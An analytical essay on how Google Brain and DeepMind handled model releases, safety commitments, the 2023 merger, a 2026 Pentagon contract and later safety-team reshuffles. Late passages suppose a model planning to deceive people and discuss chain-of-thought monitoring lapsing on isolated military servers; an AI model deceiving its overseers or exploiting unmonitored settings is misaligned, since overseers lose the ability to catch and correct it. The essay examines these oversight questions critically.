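### DeepMind's models

*Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes developing safe AI as a central motivation for DeepMind's work on Gopher. The paper argues that advanced systems must be good at language because people will need to explain subtle wishes to them and understand their explanations in return.

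Gopher wasn't ready for the public either. When instructed to act as a polite assistant, it answered that e^(iπ) + 1 equals 2 (the answer is 0), then wrote that it had no uncertainty about its answers. In a separate experiment, researchers used Gopher to write questions that led this assistant to insult users and tell discriminatory jokes. DeepMind's researchers thought developers should address many such harms after the main training, by adjusting the model for each use, monitoring it and perhaps releasing it in stages. For example, a translation model may have to reproduce abusive language that a chatbot should avoid.

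DeepMind didn't release Chinchilla or Flamingo, a model it described in a 2022 paper. In September 2022 it announced Sparrow, a chatbot trained on people's ratings of its answers, but never opened it to the public.

An outside comparison also found little difference between the labs. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorted models from fully closed to fully open, with Imagen and Gopher as examples of fully closed models. Google and DeepMind were the most common developers of closed systems. Solaiman worked at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, but it is fairly easy to check whether outsiders can use a model.

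### What the labs gave away

Both labs were much less cautious about publishing their methods. "Attention Is All You Need" described the transformer in enough detail for anyone, including OpenAI, to build one. Google also let people download two trained language models, BERT and T5.

Researchers disagree about how much the transformer sped up the field. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that switching to it was like having seven times as much computing power, while all the better methods of the previous nine years together were worth a factor of about 20,000. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer's share is

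log 7 / log 20,000 ≈ 20%

or nearly two years of progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that gains from better methods grow with the scale of training. For a large model in 2023, it credited the switch to transformers with a factor of 352 out of a total of 3,360, which makes the share 72%. This second figure extrapolates from much smaller experiments. Neither estimate can show how soon somebody else would have invented something as good if Google had kept the transformer secret.

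DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), also helped competitors by showing how best to use a fixed amount of computing power. DeepMind's researchers trained over 400 models and found that developers should increase parameters and training tokens (words or pieces of words) in equal proportion. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, so four times the computing power is enough to train a model twice as large on twice as much text. Most developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Chinchilla used as much computing power as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data, and it beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests.

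Any company with enough computers could now train a better model that was also cheaper to run, without access to Chinchilla. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still measures other developers' models against the Chinchilla rule, although many developers now train small models on far more text than it recommends to make them cheaper to use.

Withholding a model mainly stops the public from misusing it. Publishing a training method mainly helps rival labs, so if the main danger is an arms race, as Shane Legg had feared, publishing the Chinchilla results may have been riskier than releasing Gopher would have been.

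### ChatGPT and Bard

At a staff meeting in December 2022, a Google employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity, given that it already had LaMDA for a while. Jeff Dean replied that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", Entrepreneur reported. He accepted that ChatGPT met a real need, according to 9to5Google (2022).

Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft showed a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Both companies' previews contained factual errors. Microsoft soon had to limit the length of Bing's chats because some of its replies were disturbing, which suggests that Google's earlier caution had been sensible. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain in March.

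Google told the Journal that it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years, which may well be true but doesn't explain the timing of the release. Google also said that, with so much excitement about the technology, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

### Why did they hold back?

Cost is the weakest explanation for withholding these models. LaMDA would have been expensive to run for Assistant's users because it drafted several replies and could search repeatedly before answering. But Meena was small, and publishing Imagen's code would have cost Google almost nothing.

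Company-wide review explains more, because the AI Principles covered both labs. However, the same principles were in force when Google announced Bard.

The researchers' concern about harm seems genuine, because the faults they reported in Imagen and Parti were specific and embarrassing. But their papers had to pass Google's internal review, so they would not have disclosed it if Google was withholding the models to protect its advertising income.

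Fear for Google's reputation and search business fits the timing best. Current and former employees told the Journal that executives worried about both, and Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* also stressed the threat to search advertising. A chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to click on links and adverts. Google had a lot to lose and little to gain from a release until ChatGPT came out, after which it could lose users by waiting. TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times* quoted a Morgan Stanley analyst on the fear that language models would take market share from Google.

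DeepMind's mission therefore explains little of its caution about releasing models, since Brain held back about as much without one. OpenAI's record supports this. Its founders also said they wanted AI to benefit humanity, and it released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019, but it went on to release ChatGPT to the public.

DeepMind's mission may still have affected what its staff wanted. At Google, researchers pushed for releases and executives refused them, so the Meena team would probably have given outsiders access in 2020 if allowed. No similar campaign at DeepMind is publicly known. Its researchers may well have been more cautious than Brain's, but this would have made little difference to what the public could use while Google's executives were refusing releases.

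## What became of each lab's commitments after the 2023 merger?

On 20 April 2023 Google merged Brain and DeepMind to form Google DeepMind, which left no separate labs to compare. DeepMind's founders had made their promises while running a separate research lab that released few products, and they now had to keep those promises while building Google's most important product.

So far the safety research has survived, but most of the promises that limited what Google could do have not.

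### Who ran the merged lab?

Less than five months after ChatGPT's release, Sundar Pichai said that combining the labs would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI", according to Fortune (2023). Demis Hassabis became chief executive of the new lab, and Shane Legg stayed as chief AGI scientist. Jeff Dean became Google's chief scientist and later helped lead work on Gemini, the company's main family of AI models.

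The merger put people from DeepMind who had warned about AI for years in charge of most of Google's work on it, but they lost the distance from products that had made caution fairly easy for them. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, two messages to staff from Pichai and Hassabis in August 2026, Hassabis called the lab "the AI engine room of Google" and said the Gemini app had over 950 million monthly users.

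In early 2024, Google also split up its Responsible Innovation team, about 30 people who checked projects against the company's AI Principles. The team's founder, Jen Gennai, had just left her post. According to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, 90% of the staff moved to trust and safety, a group that fights abuse of Google's services and is part of its global affairs division.

That April, Google moved the Responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind to bring them "closer to where the models are built and scaled", as Google's *Building for our AI future* put it. These seem to have been the teams that Marian Croak took over in 2021, so whatever remained of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell's group probably ended up in Hassabis's lab.

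The merged lab's main new safety commitment was its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024. The framework sets thresholds, called critical capability levels, at which a model could do severe harm without precautions, for example by giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon. The lab tests its models as they improve and plans protections when one gets close to a threshold. A September 2025 revision added harmful manipulation to the list and expanded its coverage of models that might undermine human control. Version 3.1 also covers monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

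The framework is far more concrete than anything the public saw from DeepMind's ethics board. However, Google DeepMind writes the thresholds, runs the tests and can revise the rules, so the framework gives no outsider the power to stop a release.

Technical safety research also continued, and by 2024 the lab had an AGI safety and alignment team that included an interpretability group. DeepMind's safety programme therefore survived the merger, whereas Brain's agenda on accidents had not survived its lead author's departure.

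### Limits on publishing and criticism

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former staff said that papers on generative AI that managers considered strategic had to wait six months. The lab was also reluctant to release work that would help competitors or make Gemini look worse than other models. One researcher couldn't imagine the lab publishing the transformer paper now.

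Keeping a training method secret may slow an arms race, although Google also had an obvious commercial reason to do it. Holding back unflattering comparisons, by contrast, makes nobody safer and resembles the "sensitive topics" reviews that Google's researchers complained about in 2020.

Some staff also had contracts that forbade them to criticise Google for the rest of their lives. The Washington Post revealed this on 3 November 2026, and Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) summarises its report. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in Britain, had resigned in October over Google's military work and told the BBC she had decided to ignore the ban. Colleagues then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. Dozens joined an internal discussion, and some brought up George Orwell's *1984*. One employee told the Post that the clause was meant "to basically intimidate people", even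 if Google couldn't enforce it (Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026).

A Google executive told staff that the company doesn't apply the lifetime restriction to people who have left. Google has dropped it for new employees, but IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that existing contracts are unchanged. Staff want Google to amend those too, so that they don't have to rely on its word. British law protects some whistleblowers regardless of their contracts, but doesn't cover every public criticism.

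The clause also makes DeepMind's quiet record before the merger less reassuring. With the invented figures used earlier, an 80% chance of a public scandal at a lab that punishes critics and 5% at a tolerant one, the lack of a scandal left a 17% chance that DeepMind punished critics. If lifetime bans cut the 80% to 50%, that rises to

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.95) ≈ 34%

It isn't publicly clear when DeepMind began using the clause. If it did so only after the merger, the earlier estimate stands.

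### The Pentagon contract

In 2018 roughly 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google gave up the work. That year Hassabis, Legg, Dean and DeepMind signed a pledge organised by the Future of Life Institute. They promised to "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Google's AI Principles also ruled out weapons until the company removed that exclusion in February 2025. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal* notes that Hassabis co-wrote the announcement.

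In early 2026, the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful" purposes. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered military contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic went to court. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's language, and in late April Google accepted it for classified networks.

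Google's contract states that its AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google cannot veto lawful operations, and it must help adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, asked experts to compare this with OpenAI's deal. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said OpenAI seemed to have a contractual guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, which Google lacked, but he cautioned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine that guarantee. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

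The word "lawful" rules out less than it might seem to. Legal experts say American agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which can amount to mass surveillance without breaking the law.

Google defended the deal. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, responded to employees' concerns the day after reports of the signing, according to Miller's *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (2026), and a memo told staff that the company "proudly" works with the American military. Google could also point to its competitors, because on 1 May the government named it as one of eight companies with agreements for classified networks, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports. Anthropic's treatment showed that refusing could have serious consequences.

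Google still turned down some military work. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to records seen by Bloomberg. Officially it blamed a lack of resources. The company could still reject a project that was obviously a weapon, but under a general contract for classified use, it may never learn what the military does with the model.

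Protest had much less effect than in 2018. More than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse classified work, according to Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026), and about a thousand had signed by early May. Fortune (2026) reported that 98% of the members of one union at Google DeepMind who voted backed a bid to organise against military uses, though the vote didn't measure support among other staff. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Layoffs across the industry had also weakened employees' bargaining position.

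### What Turner asked of Dean and Hassabis

*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) is the fullest inside account. Its author, Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who left the company on 9 June 2026, describes spending months trying to stop the contract. He thought Google would readily accept losing a hundred ordinary engineers but not losing Dean, so he concentrated on Dean.

Dean was already sympathetic. In a 25 February post reproduced by Firstpost, he wrote that mass surveillance violates the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches under the American constitution. Turner organised a petition, signed by about 250 colleagues, asking Dean to do everything he could to stop any deal that crossed the lines Anthropic had drawn. In March, with Turner's encouragement, Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, a bold step for a senior executive whose company was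 negotiating with the same department. Some officials reportedly became warier of Google as a result, fearing it might back out of a deal as it had in 2018.

On 17 March, Turner brought a 25-page proposal for limits on military AI to a lunch with Dean. It would require human control over each use of force and bar the use of AI to turn bulk data into intelligence about people not already under investigation. The company's chief scientist would appoint seven senior staff to review contracts, including two from Google's cloud business. The reviewers could only advise, but a yearly report to all AI employees would disclose any case in which executives overruled them. A neutral auditor would check that the military kept to the terms.

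Turner suggested that Dean lead the reviewers. Turner writes that Dean didn't take up the idea, but declines to describe the rest of the conversation.

Turner then messaged Hassabis on 1 April. By his account, Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. One of them sent him to more junior colleagues, who liked it but said an answer would take months. Turner warned that this might be too slow, since the Pentagon had given its AI contractors until 8 July to accept the new terms. The senior staff never gave him a verdict, and Google signed within the month. Turner learned of the deal from a group chat at 11:45 one night.

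| What Turner reports | Evidence apart from his account |
|---|---|
| Dean opposed mass surveillance and supported Anthropic in court | Dean's public post and his signature on the brief |
| Staff petitioned Dean to stop a bad deal | The New York Times reported on the petition |
| Senior managers told him Google wouldn't accept "all lawful use" | None |
| Dean didn't take up the proposal for a review body | None |
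| Hassabis referred the proposal to policy staff, who never gave a verdict | None |
| Dean didn't threaten to resign | None, and Turner presents this as a guess |

Turner admits that readers can't verify his accounts of private conversations and asks them to weight those accounts accordingly. He had also just resigned in protest. But he was open about what he was leaving out, and he praised Dean where he thought Dean deserved it, so there's no particular reason to doubt his account of the events he witnessed.

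Turner's guess about Dean is much shakier. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he reasons that if Dean had threatened to leave, the contract would contain at least some binding limits. Yet he agrees that the Pentagon would have rejected his own proposal, leaving Google to sign or walk away, so Dean could have threatened to resign and still lost the argument. OpenAI apparently got slightly better terms, so some concession may have been possible, but the contract doesn't show what Dean said to Pichai.

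Neither Dean nor Hassabis seems to have replied publicly to Turner's account. Hassabis came closest in an interview after the 2025 change to the AI Principles. He said that the world had become more dangerous, that companies needed to work with governments, and that "Nothing's changed about our principles", since the test had always been whether benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. Turner objects that people commit to principles in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of them later. He's right that the change was real, because the old principles named uses that Google would refuse and the new ones left the company to decide case by case.

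### Did the signers break their pledge?

Nobody has shown publicly that the military has used Gemini in an autonomous weapon. One Google DeepMind researcher who opposed the contract told Nolan that today's language models are too large and slow to run on something like a drone. A signer could therefore argue that selling a general-purpose model without a ban on autonomous weapons isn't the same as supporting those weapons.

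Turner replies that Google gave up the right to restrict such uses while supplying a customer that openly wants autonomous weapons. He thinks the signers should have explained why staying was consistent with the pledge, renounced it, or left. That seems a fair demand. Google's leaders may not have broken the letter of the pledge, but they accepted terms that prevent them from finding out whether they are keeping it.

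The contract also creates a problem for AI safety in the sense that DeepMind's founders cared about. A model that planned to deceive people might reveal the plan in its chain of thought, but trained staff have to read that reasoning or run a system that does. Turner expects Google to supply the military with models on servers cut off from Google's own network, where its engineers could not monitor them. This arrangement is Turner's inference, though classified systems normally require such isolation. Unless the military develops the same expertise, some of the lab's most powerful models could run in a very sensitive setting with less monitoring than an ordinary customer's chatbot.

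Hassabis had argued that having a trusted voice in Google's decisions would do more for safety than a formal structure. His influence may have prevented something worse, and the drone contest shows that internal objections could still succeed. But it's hard to see what Google's trust in him achieved in this case, because he co-wrote the announcement that removed the weapons exclusion, and the contract that followed contained no binding limit on the uses he had pledged not to support.

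### The changes of August and September 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, saying he wanted time to influence how AGI turns out. Google didn't appoint another chief executive. Instead, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had worked at DeepMind since its early days, took over as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai. Three engineers told Fortune (2026) that this meant the lab was losing some of its independence and that power was moving from London to California. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend".

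Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Dean left Google the same day, after 27 years. A spokesperson said the two moves were not connected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Turner welcomed Dean's exit as consistent with the 2018 pledge but acknowledged that no public information tied it to the Pentagon contract. Dean said he left for the fun and freedom of a start-up, and that Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep the departing group.

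If Dean did leave in protest, he still left on unusually good terms with Google, which is a founding investor in his new company, Discovery Loop, and will supply it with computing. The company aims to automate machine learning research, according to 赵 in *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务*, an article on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn. Many safety researchers worry about this because AI that improves AI could advance faster than people can check it. Dean seems about as optimistic about advanced AI as he was at Brain.

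Three weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving its AI responsibility team, about 90 people, from Google DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the move to early September. The team tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies how chatbots affect people psychologically.

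Staff worried that they would lose independence and see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, which would make it harder to ask the right questions. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in Google DeepMind, but Google refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. The company said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". Helen King, the vice-president in charge of the team, promised that the team would keep its work, headcount and access to computing and to Google DeepMind, and that Google would still support outside publication. Darth Sahara (2026) reports her assurances in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, a Russian news item that draws on the business site Quartz.

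In 2024 Google moved its Responsible AI teams into the lab to be near the models. In 2026 it reversed that reasoning and moved the responsibility team out of the lab and into global affairs, to be near other responsibility teams. It can help if testers don't report to the people racing to release a model, but global affairs exists partly to defend Google to governments, and an unwelcome test result could make that job harder. Its president, Walker, had defended the Pentagon contract in April.

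The accounts of the move were written before it took effect, so they cover what staff feared and what King promised, but not how much access the team has had since. Under the plan, Google DeepMind would keep its safety research teams, while the staff who test Gemini for weapons risks would work for global affairs.
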